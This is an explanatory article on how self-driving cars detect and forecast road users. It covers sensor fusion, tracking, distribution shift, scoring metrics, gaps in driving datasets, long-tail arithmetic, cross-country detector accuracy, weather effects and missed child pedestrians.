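# Failures of learned perception and behaviour prediction in self-driving cars

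## How does a self-driving car get from sensor readings to a forecast of what others will do?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software take over some or all of the driving. The software has to identify what is around the car and estimate where each of those things will be a few seconds later. Most of the knowledge it uses to do this comes from data rather than handwritten rules. Engineers record traffic from vehicles on public roads, have people label what the recordings contain, and fit statistical models to the labelled data. Such a model can work very well on scenes that resemble its recordings but badly on others.

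Products called "self-driving" place very different duties on the person inside. With driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, a human must supervise the whole time. A driverless car has no human driver to fall back on. The engineering society SAE International grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), with driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, uses "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software perform the entire driving task for sustained periods. At Level 3 a person must still take over on request, while a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, tested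 a Level 3 system on freeways in 2012. Waymo (2020) reports that its drivers trusted the system too much and did not watch the road closely enough to take control when needed, and gives this as an important reason for building cars that need no driver.

A Level 4 car drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day its makers designed it for. This domain can be as narrow as one fixed route in daylight. Waymo's software will not plan a route that leaves the mapped area, and in a sudden snowstorm the car should stop safely and wait.

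### One cyclist, stage by stage

Waymo (2019) published a video in which a car's software forecasts that a cyclist will leave the bike lane to get around a parked trailer. In the traditional, modular design, several programs turn sensor readings into a forecast like this, each working on the output of the one before.

Cameras record colour and shape, which the software needs to read traffic lights and road signs. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses a second and times their return to produce a cloud of points with measured distances, by day or night. Radar measures speed and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The software combines the data from all three, a step called sensor fusion, because each sensor covers gaps in the others. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a stop sign in a camera image that lidar data show to be a reflection in a shop window.

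The car also uses a map at this stage. Waymo maps each new area in detail before service starts, down to lane markers and kerbs. The car finds its own position by matching live sensor readings against this map, which also shows where the cyclist's lane runs.

The next step is detection, in which a learned model turns the sensor data into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class from a fixed list ("cyclist", "pedestrian", "car") and usually a confidence score. The model learns from recordings in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes by hand. The class matters in later steps because pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists can look alike, as Waymo's 2020 report notes, but pedestrians move more slowly and change direction more suddenly.

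Tracking links the boxes from successive moments and treats them as the same rider, which gives the software a history that a single box lacks. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, describes the widely used Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. It carries the last estimate of position and speed forward to the present, then corrects that estimate towards the new detection, strongly if detections are precise and weakly if they are noisy. If the box moves half a metre in each tenth of a second, the estimated speed settles at 5 metres per second. Engineers write the filter's motion model by hand, while newer trackers also learn to match objects by appearance. In the open-source driving software Autoware, another component uses the track to fill in when the detector's output suddenly drops out, so the software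 need not lose the cyclist because of one bad frame.

Behaviour prediction turns the track into a forecast. The simplest method extends the current motion with a physical formula. It needs no training, but it would predict that this cyclist rides straight into the trailer. Autoware also offers a forecaster that uses the map's lanes and hand-set numbers, such as the minimum speed at which it applies to an object. A learned forecaster for the same platform takes in the lane map and the past states of all tracked road users, and returns several possible trajectories for each road user, each with a score. In one, the cyclist might brake behind the trailer, and in another, swing out into the car's lane. The training recordings need little labelling by hand, because the next few seconds show where each road user went.

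The planner receives the objects and their forecasts and chooses the car's own path and speed. For example, when a cyclist's lane is closed ahead, Waymo's planner can slow down or leave room well in advance. A control layer then converts the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. Planners often include traffic law and safety limits as explicit rules, although Waymo stated in 2021 that perception, behaviour prediction and planning all used learned models.

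Stratil and colleagues count forecasting as part of perception, while Waymo and the Department of Transportation study treat it as a separate function. Separating the two helps sort faults, because missing an object needs a different fix from detecting it correctly but predicting the wrong path. Khan and colleagues reprint a list of typical wrong outputs from earlier work. It puts missed objects, "ghost" objects that do not exist, wrong positions and wrong classes under perception, and wrong trajectories under prediction.

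The same study sorted the reports that companies testing in California file when a car leaves autonomous mode. Over 2022 and 2023, prediction accounted for about 24 percent of the reports with a known cause, planning for 21 percent and perception for 17 percent. These shares are weak evidence of how often each stage fails, because Apple filed about 73 percent of the 2022 reports, test drivers often took over out of caution, and the one-line explanations give the function that fell short but not the root cause.

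Errors also pass from one module to the next. If the detector places the cyclist half a metre too far left, the tracker may compute a sideways speed that does not exist, and the forecaster will project it forward. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out that modules often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. Those descriptors leave out other useful information, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which is a good clue that the cyclist is about to swerve.

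An end-to-end model addresses this loss by training one network to map sensor readings to a driving path or to controls. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a small neural network from 1989 that turned camera and laser images into steering commands. In training, the error in the final path flows back through the whole network, so the network can keep whatever information helps it drive, including information no engineer thought to list. However, according to Stratil and colleagues, the system loses its explicit perception outputs, which makes it harder to explain and validate. In practice, modular and end-to-end designs overlap. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's research head Dragomir Anguelov treats "end-to-end" as a training strategy that a modular system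 can also use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid in which error signals pass through the entire model in training, but the model still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer checks each planned trajectory before the car follows it.

### When the road differs from the recordings

Both designs depend on their training data. If x is an input, such as a camera image or a track, and y is the right answer, such as the object's class or future path, then p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is the probability of each answer given that input. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, also known as distribution shift, as any change in the joint distribution of x and y between two settings. The change can be in p(x), p(y|x), or both.

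In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a cyclist in a dark, grainy image is still "cyclist", but the training data contained few such images.

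In **label shift**, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. Suppose 60 percent of cyclists and 20 percent of pedestrians appear as the same blurred shape at a distance. In a city where 10 percent of road users are cyclists and the rest are pedestrians, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 percent, that the shape is a cyclist. In a city where 40 percent are cyclists, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67 percent. A model trained in the first city will classify such shapes as pedestrians too often in the second. If engineers know the new frequencies, they can use the same theorem to correct the model's probabilities. A class that was absent from training is harder to handle because the model has no label for it.

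In **concept shift**, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but p(y|x) changes, so the same input now implies a different outcome. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a pedestrian crossing and approaching at 30 kilometres an hour. The right forecast is that it will stop if the town's drivers usually yield, and that it will keep going if they seldom do. Better sensors would not help, because the car's track is identical in both cases.

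Moving a car to a new place in practice combines these cases. Hodge and colleagues give a US-designed car imported to Britain as an example of covariate shift, because vehicle types, weather and road layout differ. But people in Britain also drive on the left, so the same position on the road implies different things about oncoming traffic.

Even within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers permit it to drive, a car can encounter things its training data do not cover. In an example from the same review, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the model may still not have learned it if it appears in only a handful of training images.

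### How researchers score detection

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. The usual test of a match is intersection over union, which is the area (or volume) that two boxes share divided by the area (or volume) they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. Seen from above, a cyclist might fill a box 1.8 metres long and 0.6 metres wide. If the detector places that box 0.3 metres too far to one side, the overlap is 0.54 square metres, the union is 1.62, and the score is 0.33. The same sideways error on a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide gives a score of 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the car counts as found and the cyclist as missed, so scores for small and large road users are not directly comparable. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by matching boxes on the distance between their centres.

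The detection rate is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object. If a set of scenes contains 100 cyclists and the detector outputs 90 cyclist boxes, 80 of them correct, the detection rate is 80 percent and precision is 89 percent. Engineers can raise the detection rate by accepting boxes with lower confidence scores, but this usually produces more false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off by averaging precision over all detection rates from 0 to 100 percent. It gives a distant cyclist across a junction the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

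### How researchers score forecasts

Forecasts need a different measure, called displacement error, which is the straight-line distance between the forecast position and the position the road user reached. The earlier example of a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second can illustrate this, with a forecast that the cyclist continues straight on. The first coordinate is metres forward, and the second is metres to the left.

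| Time | Forecast | Actual position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0.5) | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | (10, 0) | (9.1, 1.2) | 1.5 m |
| 3 s | (15, 0) | (13.2, 2.4) | 3.0 m |

At three seconds, for instance, the distance is the square root of 1.8² + 2.4², which is 3.0 metres. The average displacement error is (0.5 + 1.5 + 3.0) / 3, about 1.67 metres. The final displacement error is the last distance, 3.0 metres.

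Because forecasters return several trajectories, researchers often report a best-of-k error, which scores only the closest of k candidates. Suppose a second candidate swings around the trailer and has errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres. The best-of-2 average error is then 0.3 metres, even if the model gave that candidate a probability of only 10 percent. The planner, however, must act before anyone knows which candidate was right. The miss rate is the share of cases in which all k candidates stray more than a set distance from the true path, commonly 2 metres. Some benchmarks check only the final point, while others check the whole path.

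Forecast error figures also depend on the model's inputs. *Lanelet2 for nuScenes* (2023) reports a best-of-5 average error of 1.09 and a miss rate of 0.18 for paths built from a map, but its method used the road users' true speeds, which a car could not know in advance. The paper says that comparing these results with those of ordinary forecasters is unfair.

All these scores come from open-loop tests, which compare a model's output with a recording without letting the output affect what happens next. Open-loop tests can also evaluate a planner, but if it chooses to pass the cyclist closely, the recorded cyclist rides on undisturbed. A small steering error also disappears at the next frame, because the recording puts the car back where the human driver had it. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in simulation, and its actions affect what it meets next. Steering errors can then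 add up until the car reaches positions that hardly appear in the training recordings. Waymo's engineers also vary the recorded situations, for example by changing the speed of oncoming vehicles. A simulated cyclist who always gives way will make a careless planner look safe, so closed-loop results are reliable only if the simulated road users behave realistically.

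## What does street-view training data leave out?

Detectors and forecasters learn from street-view recordings, and researchers usually test them on other recordings from the same collection. If a situation is missing from the collection, the model does not learn to handle it, and the test does not reveal the failure.

Companies keep most of their recordings private, so outsiders can examine only the public datasets. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers from 2012 to 2026 that presented new real-world driving data, together covering nearly 50 countries. Research has concentrated on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which cover a handful of cities in Germany, the US and Singapore. Many of the other datasets are small, hard to find or stored in incompatible formats, and some download links no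 longer work.

### What the main datasets contain

KITTI, from 2012, holds camera and lidar recordings from in and around Karlsruhe. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents camera images of inner-city streets in which annotators gave every pixel a class. Mapillary Vistas consists of street photographs that many people took with phones and other cameras. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses video clips that tens of thousands of drivers uploaded. The last two sets in the table come from developers of self-driving cars and include lidar. They are *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) and the Waymo Open Dataset, which *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes.

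| Dataset | Places | Amount | Weather | Time of day | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 22 scenes, 1.5 hours | No rain | No night | 8 |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | 25,000 labelled images | No heavy rain or snow | Day | 30 (19 in the benchmark) |
| Mapillary Vistas | Worldwide | 25,000 images | Includes rain | Day and night | 66 or 152 |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | 100,000 clips, about 1,100 hours | Includes rain and snow | About half night | 10 for boxes, 40 for pixels |
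| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 hours | 19.4% rain | 11.6% night | 23 (10 in the detection test) |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 hours | Includes rain | 81% day, 10% night, 9% dawn | 4 |

The entries for KITTI and Vistas come from a comparison by Caesar and colleagues. They count 152 classes in Vistas, whereas *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) counts 66. Waymo's time-of-day shares cover its 1,000 training and validation scenes.

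The two datasets from self-driving developers together contain only about 12 hours of driving and cover little ground. Sun and colleagues measured the area close to the recording cars' routes as 76 square kilometres for their own dataset and 5 for nuScenes.

### Newer sets for rare events and more places

Some later datasets cover places or situations that older ones underrepresent. According to *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024), the Indian Driving Dataset has 10,000 labelled images of roads that often lack clear lanes or pavements. NVIDIA's Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles dataset covers thousands of cities in 25 countries, according to Yoo and colleagues, but all of them are in the US and Europe. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios from routes adjusted to pass many construction zones. Even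 in this set, 88 percent of the scenarios are in daylight, and the researchers count night driving as part of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's dataset of the same name, a set of rare events for testing end-to-end models. To find these events, the researchers used automatic rules to search Waymo's driving logs for situations such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking the way. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the rules selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of those miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

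The published set has 4,021 20-second segments in 11 groups. The paper reports a total of about 12 hours, but that many segments would last about 22 hours. Most segments come from three cities, which the paper does not name, and some other cities appear only in the test portion.

The rules rely on labels that Waymo's own software had already attached to the logs, including detected objects and their tracks, so they may miss objects that the software didn't detect. Waymo also searched for rare objects with Gemini, a model from its sister company Google, and staff picked some scenes by hand. These additions should recover part of what the rules miss.

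WOD-E2E uses its own score, because displacement error penalises a safe swerve if the recorded car braked instead. Human raters score three candidate paths from 0 to 10. A model's path gets the same score as a rated path if the two are close at three and five seconds; at three seconds, the tolerance is at most 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. Beyond the tolerance, the score falls exponentially to a minimum of 4. Training a baseline model on the new segments of rare events raised its score on similar scenarios only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22.

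### How the gaps arise

The first cause of gaps in street-view data is the choice of routes and recording days. The Cityscapes team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which it thought needed specialised techniques and datasets, and recorded only from spring to autumn. The nuScenes cars averaged 16 kilometres an hour in a few districts of Boston and Singapore, so the data can include little driving on fast roads. KITTI shows quieter suburban traffic. Cordts and colleagues counted 0.8 people per image in KITTI, compared with 7.0 in Cityscapes.

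Labelling narrows the data further because it is slow. Finely labelling one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, so the team chose 5,000 of several hundred thousand frames for fine labelling. For BDD100K's image tasks, annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of each clip, whatever it showed. The nuScenes team instead picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes from 15 hours of driving, favouring dense traffic, rare classes and risky behaviour. Hand-picking scenes puts more rare events into the data, but the frequencies no longer match those on the road, which is a source of label shift.

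Annotators can also record only what their instructions allow. In the Waymo Open Dataset they drew boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, so a deer or a fallen ladder has no box. Training usually treats everything without a box as background, so the detector learns to output nothing there. Cityscapes annotators marked unclear regions as "void", which both training and scoring ignore. The benchmark also dropped 11 of the 30 classes because they were too rare.

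Forecasting data can inherit these omissions. Waymo publishes a separate motion dataset from six US cities. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) notes that the dataset's tracks come from the car's perception software and later processing. If the software never detects a road user, a forecaster has no track of that road user to learn from.

Even a labelled class can have little influence on the trained model if it is rare. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, summed or averaged over all examples. The most common class in nuScenes has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest. Suppose an adjustment would reduce the loss on a single rare object by 5 but add 0.001 to the loss on each of 10,000 cars. The total would rise by 10 − 5 = 5, so training would not favour the adjustment, even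 though it would fix a serious error and barely increase the loss on each car.

BDD100K's tracking data contain 97,000 cars but only 34 trains. Yu and colleagues trained three models in different ways, and in a separate test of pixel labelling, all three scored 0 on trains and about 90 out of 100 on cars.

Engineers can give rare examples more weight in the training loss, but this does not add variety to the data. The Waymo Open Dataset has 67,000 lidar boxes around cyclists, compared with 6.1 million around vehicles. The cyclist boxes come from only 620 tracks, so each track has an average of 108 views of the same rider in the same clothes.

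### What companies do not publish

Private collections are far larger than the public ones. The logs Waymo searched in its trial covered 6.4 million miles and were only a recent part of its database. However, size is a poor measure of coverage. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in 2026 that less than 1 percent of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew.

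Outsiders generally do not know which cities and seasons the companies' training data covers, which classes the annotators use, or how many examples each class has. A gap in nuScenes therefore does not prove that a commercial car's training data has the same gap. A car's failure to react to an unusual vehicle is also weak evidence of a gap, because the car may have been trained on many examples of that vehicle and failed for another reason.

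### The arithmetic of rare events

More driving fills some gaps, and a simple model shows how fast. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring independently and on average once per million miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. The probability that a given kind has not occurred after *m* million miles is e^(−*m*), where e is about 2.718.

After one million miles of collection, about 37 percent of the kinds, or 368, remain unseen, and a car meets one of them about every 2,700 miles. After five million miles, about seven kinds remain unseen, and a car meets one about every 148,000 miles. In this model, each further million miles of collection divides the rate of such encounters by about 2.7.

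Collecting examples of every kind of rare situation takes longer when some kinds are much rarer than others. Suppose that 50 kinds each occur ten times per million miles, and 5,000 kinds each occur once per ten million miles. Each group accounts for 500 encounters per million miles, so a car still meets a rare situation every 1,000 miles on average. The training data will soon include the 50 more common kinds, but it will take much longer to include the other 5,000.

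| Miles collected | Distance between unseen kinds, equal frequencies | Distance between unseen kinds, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,700 miles | 2,200 miles |
| 5 million | 148,000 miles | 3,300 miles |
| 10 million | 22 million miles | 5,400 miles |

In general, a kind that occurs *r* times per mile contributes *r* × e^(−*rT*) to the rate of encounters with unseen kinds after *T* miles. This contribution is largest when *r* equals 1/*T*. The kinds that contribute most are therefore those that occur about once in the distance already driven, and more driving shifts the problem to rarer kinds.

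The model optimistically assumes that the system can learn a kind of situation from one sighting, and that the recording cars drive where that situation occurs. A fleet that collects data only in Phoenix will not record a snow-covered junction, however many miles it drives.

### Does a heavy tail limit learning by patching?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, uses similar arithmetic to argue that repeatedly driving, finding failures and fixing them can reach a limit. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles.

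If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers will fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal about 1 percent of them. Even if engineers fix every kind they find, the average distance between surprises will grow only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

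Nobody has measured which case is closer to real traffic, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. One reason to expect a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of very rare kinds of situation, is that ordinary things combine in many ways. Fifty ordinary features of a street scene form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A dataset may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but very few examples that show this difference.

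The essay defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where such clothing is common.

One reply to Koopman is that large fleets collect data quickly. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles in a year. In the unequal example above, a car would then meet an unseen kind only once every 297,000 miles. But in Koopman's second case, the fleet would need 2,000 years to drive 100 billion miles, and 37 percent of the kinds would still be unseen. In the meantime, it would meet about 50 surprises a year.

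The stronger reply is that a system might generalise from the cases it has seen. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, agrees that there are too many rare cases for anyone to collect them all. But he told Tech Brew that a new teenage driver copes with unfamiliar situations by reasoning about them, and that a system able to reason about how people behave would need far less data. If the 5,000 rare kinds in the arithmetic fall into 50 families of 100, and learning one member of a family teaches the system to handle the rest, it only has to encounter each family once. Each family would occur ten times per million miles, so a million miles of collection would almost certainly include them all.

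A car may also generalise only partially. If it safely handles 99 percent of the unseen kinds it meets, the distance between mishandled ones is 100 times longer. In the unequal example, after five million miles of collection, that distance would be 330,000 miles instead of 3,300, a much bigger gain than the last four million miles of collection produced.

Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that generalising from road data will help, but argues that cars must also detect when they face a surprise. So the dispute is mainly about how often a model correctly handles a kind of situation missing from its training data. This is hard to measure, because test sets contain only situations that somebody has already found and recorded.

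The nearest substitute is to test a model on data unlike its training data. Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end model, on recordings of bad weather in Northern Europe and of traffic in India. It misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. These examples are evidence against the claim that such models already generalise reliably, but they come without a failure rate, so they cannot be used to estimate the remaining risk.

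## How much accuracy do detectors lose in new places, weather and light?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a detector loses in a new place by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. They compare its score with the score of a detector trained on the second dataset, because a low score alone could mean the second dataset is harder.

### A detector from Karlsruhe on American roads

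In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared detector accuracy across five datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset, Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft Level 5 (Palo Alto). They converted them to a common format and trained a lidar detector, PointRCNN, on each separately. They counted a car as found if the intersection over union of its predicted and true boxes was above 0.7.

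The table gives average precision, out of 100, for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, with the boxes compared from above.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 88.0 | 55.8 | 47.4 | 81.7 | 45.2 |
| Argoverse | 69.5 | 79.2 | 52.5 | 86.9 | 83.8 |
| nuScenes | 49.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 89.0 | 78.8 |
| Lyft | 74.3 | 77.1 | 63.5 | 90.2 | 87.0 |
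| Waymo | 51.9 | 76.4 | 55.5 | 87.9 | 90.1 |

On Waymo's data, the detector trained in Karlsruhe scored half as high as the one trained on Waymo's own recordings when the boxes were compared from above, and 11.9 against 85.3 when they were compared in three dimensions. The detector trained on Lyft's data lost little in the comparison from above, but its three-dimensional score was only 64.7.

Sensors also affect these results. The nuScenes lidar had only 32 beams, and Waymo's data contain about ten times as many lidar points per car. The detector trained on nuScenes scored higher on Lyft's and Waymo's data than on nuScenes data, which suggested to the researchers that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

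Most of the loss came from boxes of the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes below 0.4 on KITTI, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that they had found the cars but drawn the boxes badly. When the researchers gave every detected car its true size, without changing its position or direction, the KITTI detector's three-dimensional score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

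Size errors lower the score more in three dimensions than in the view from above. If a predicted box is perfectly centred but 15 percent too small in length, width and height, its score from above is 0.85², or 0.72, and the car counts as found. In three dimensions the score is 0.85³, or 0.61, and the car counts as missed.

Lidar reaches only the sides of a car that face the sensor, so the detector estimates the rest from the cars it was trained on. When the study appeared, Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, and the best-selling vehicle in the US was a Ford pickup, about 5 metres long. The same lidar points on a rear bumper can therefore correspond to different vehicle lengths in the two countries, which is a form of concept shift.

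Wang and colleagues used average car sizes to correct for this. They calculated how much longer, wider and taller the average car was in the new place, added the difference to every labelled box in the old training data, and stretched or shrank the lidar points inside to fit. Then they trained the detector further on the altered scenes. The method needs no labelled recordings from the new place, because vehicle registries or sales figures can supply the averages.

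The correction raised the KITTI-trained detector's three-dimensional score on Waymo's data from 11.9 to 53.3, closing 56 percent of the gap to a detector trained on that data. It closed 68 percent of the gap on Argoverse and 43 percent on nuScenes. A cruder version, which added the average difference in car size to each predicted box, sometimes lowered scores. It cut the Waymo-trained detector's score on KITTI from 13.1 to 3.9, because that detector was already predicting somewhat smaller boxes for KITTI's smaller cars.

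A wrong length can still affect planning, for example when a self-driving car pulls in ahead of a lorry it has just overtaken. But the detector has found the vehicle, so the large drops in the table overstate how many cars the detectors missed. The study also covered only cars, so its main finding may not apply to pedestrians and cyclists.

### Do newer detectors travel better?

Recent results show that new models still lose accuracy on street images, but not whether the gap between countries has narrowed. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven models that locate a person in an image. The paper is mainly about printed patterns that hide the wearer from a detector, but they first measured accuracy without the patterns, using COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of general photographs, and 999 images from the Waymo Open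 Dataset, each showing one person. The table shows the percentage of people that five of the models found at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Model | COCO | PASCAL VOC | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s | 95.5 | 92.6 | 75.5 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 65.8 |
| GDINO-Base | 100.0 | 97.8 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99.4 | 94.8 | 90.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 98.7 | 91.1 | 27.6 |

The first two are conventional detectors with a fixed list of classes. GDINO-Base searches for the objects named in a written prompt, and the last two are vision-language models, which take in text and images and return the box as text. All eleven models did worse on the Waymo images than on either collection of photographs, but the loss varied greatly even among models of the same type.

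Shrinking the images, rather than unfamiliar places, may explain part of the drop. People in street images are often small, and the researchers shrank every image to 640 pixels across for detectors and 448 for vision-language models. When an image 1,920 pixels wide is shrunk to 448, a person who was 50 pixels wide ends up about 12 pixels wide. The test also didn't include a model trained on Waymo's data. Wang and colleagues used that kind of comparison to distinguish a hard dataset from an unfamiliar one.

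The scores cannot be compared with those from 2020 either, because that study tested lidar boxes around cars and used a stricter threshold. Yoo and colleagues found errors on recordings from India and Northern Europe, so the problem persists, but their results do not show whether it is getting better or worse.

### What weather and light do to the sensors

Fog droplets scatter light, so an object's contrast against the background falls with distance *d* roughly as e^(−3*d*/*V*). Here *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres from the camera appears with about 22 percent of its normal contrast.

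Lidar light crosses the fog twice. If the fog weakens it about as much as it weakens visible light, the return from the same car falls to 5 percent (e^(−3)) of its strength in clear air. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect some pulses, which can add false points.

Car radar commonly works at a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens it. But at such a long wavelength, a small antenna cannot distinguish directions finely. A radar with a resolution of one degree may merge two pedestrians walking side by side 100 metres away, where one degree is 1.7 metres wide.

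Raindrops are closer in size to the radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal, though the radar can usually still detect objects at ordinary driving distances. Rain affects cameras mainly through drops on the lens, which bend the light, and through spray from other vehicles. A wet road can also act like a mirror, reflecting headlights into the camera and lidar pulses away from the car, so the lidar records fewer points from the road surface.

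Falling snow scatters light as fog does, and large flakes can reflect lidar pulses the way solid objects do. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs. Wet snow or ice on the sensor covers can obstruct cameras, lidar and radar at once.

Glare is mainly a problem for cameras. Each pixel can record only so much light during one exposure, and above that limit a white van and the bright sky behind it give the same reading. A shorter exposure keeps detail in the bright areas but makes the shadows darker. Lidar supplies its own light and filters out most other wavelengths, so a low sun affects it less than it affects cameras. Sunlight does not affect radar.

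Lidar and radar still work in the dark, but a camera collects fewer photons, so its images are noisier. The random error in a photon count is about the square root of the count, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has an error of about 1 percent, while one that collects 100 has an error of about 10 percent. A longer exposure collects more light, but at 50 kilometres an hour a car moves almost half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects.

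### From damaged images to real darkness

Researchers can measure the effect of bad conditions by digitally damaging clear images. In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five strengths. Standard detectors kept about 30 to 60 percent of their original performance.

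*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to lidar, testing 24 detectors on 27 kinds of damage. Detectors that combined cameras with lidar were more robust, while camera-only detectors were very vulnerable to damaged images.

Digital damage is easy to add and repeat, and it lets researchers compare the same scene with and without it, but it can be unrealistic. For instance, the fog in the 2019 benchmark is a haze laid over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided generated images for this reason in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, but they found too few real images of fog or snow to analyse, and only 277 that clearly showed rain.

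The study tested eight publicly available pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from BDD100K and two European datasets, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, which was enough to compare day with night. Four were general detectors that also recognise other objects, and four were specialised for pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of people the detectors missed, averaged over each group of four from the study's figures.

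| Detectors | Adults, day | Adults, night | Children, day | Children, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.1 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 46.1 |
| Specialised for pedestrians | 29.5 | 62.7 | 49.2 | 80.3 |

The specialised detectors did much worse at night. A likely reason is that their developers worked mainly with CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. The study did not test this by retraining the detectors. The day and night images also come from different mixes of streets and cameras, so darkness may not explain the whole difference.

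Li and colleagues measured these miss rates on fairly easy cases, counting only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. But tracking and lidar can often make up for a miss in a single image.

### Do detectors miss some pedestrians more often?

On average across all images, the eight detectors missed 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. The gap appeared with every detector on every dataset and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations.

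Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and fill fewer pixels. They found that both children and missed pedestrians tended to have small bounding boxes. This fits their explanation, but a shortage of children in the training data could produce the same pattern. Their own labels cover 591 children and 19,524 adults. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are the same size would help separate the two causes.

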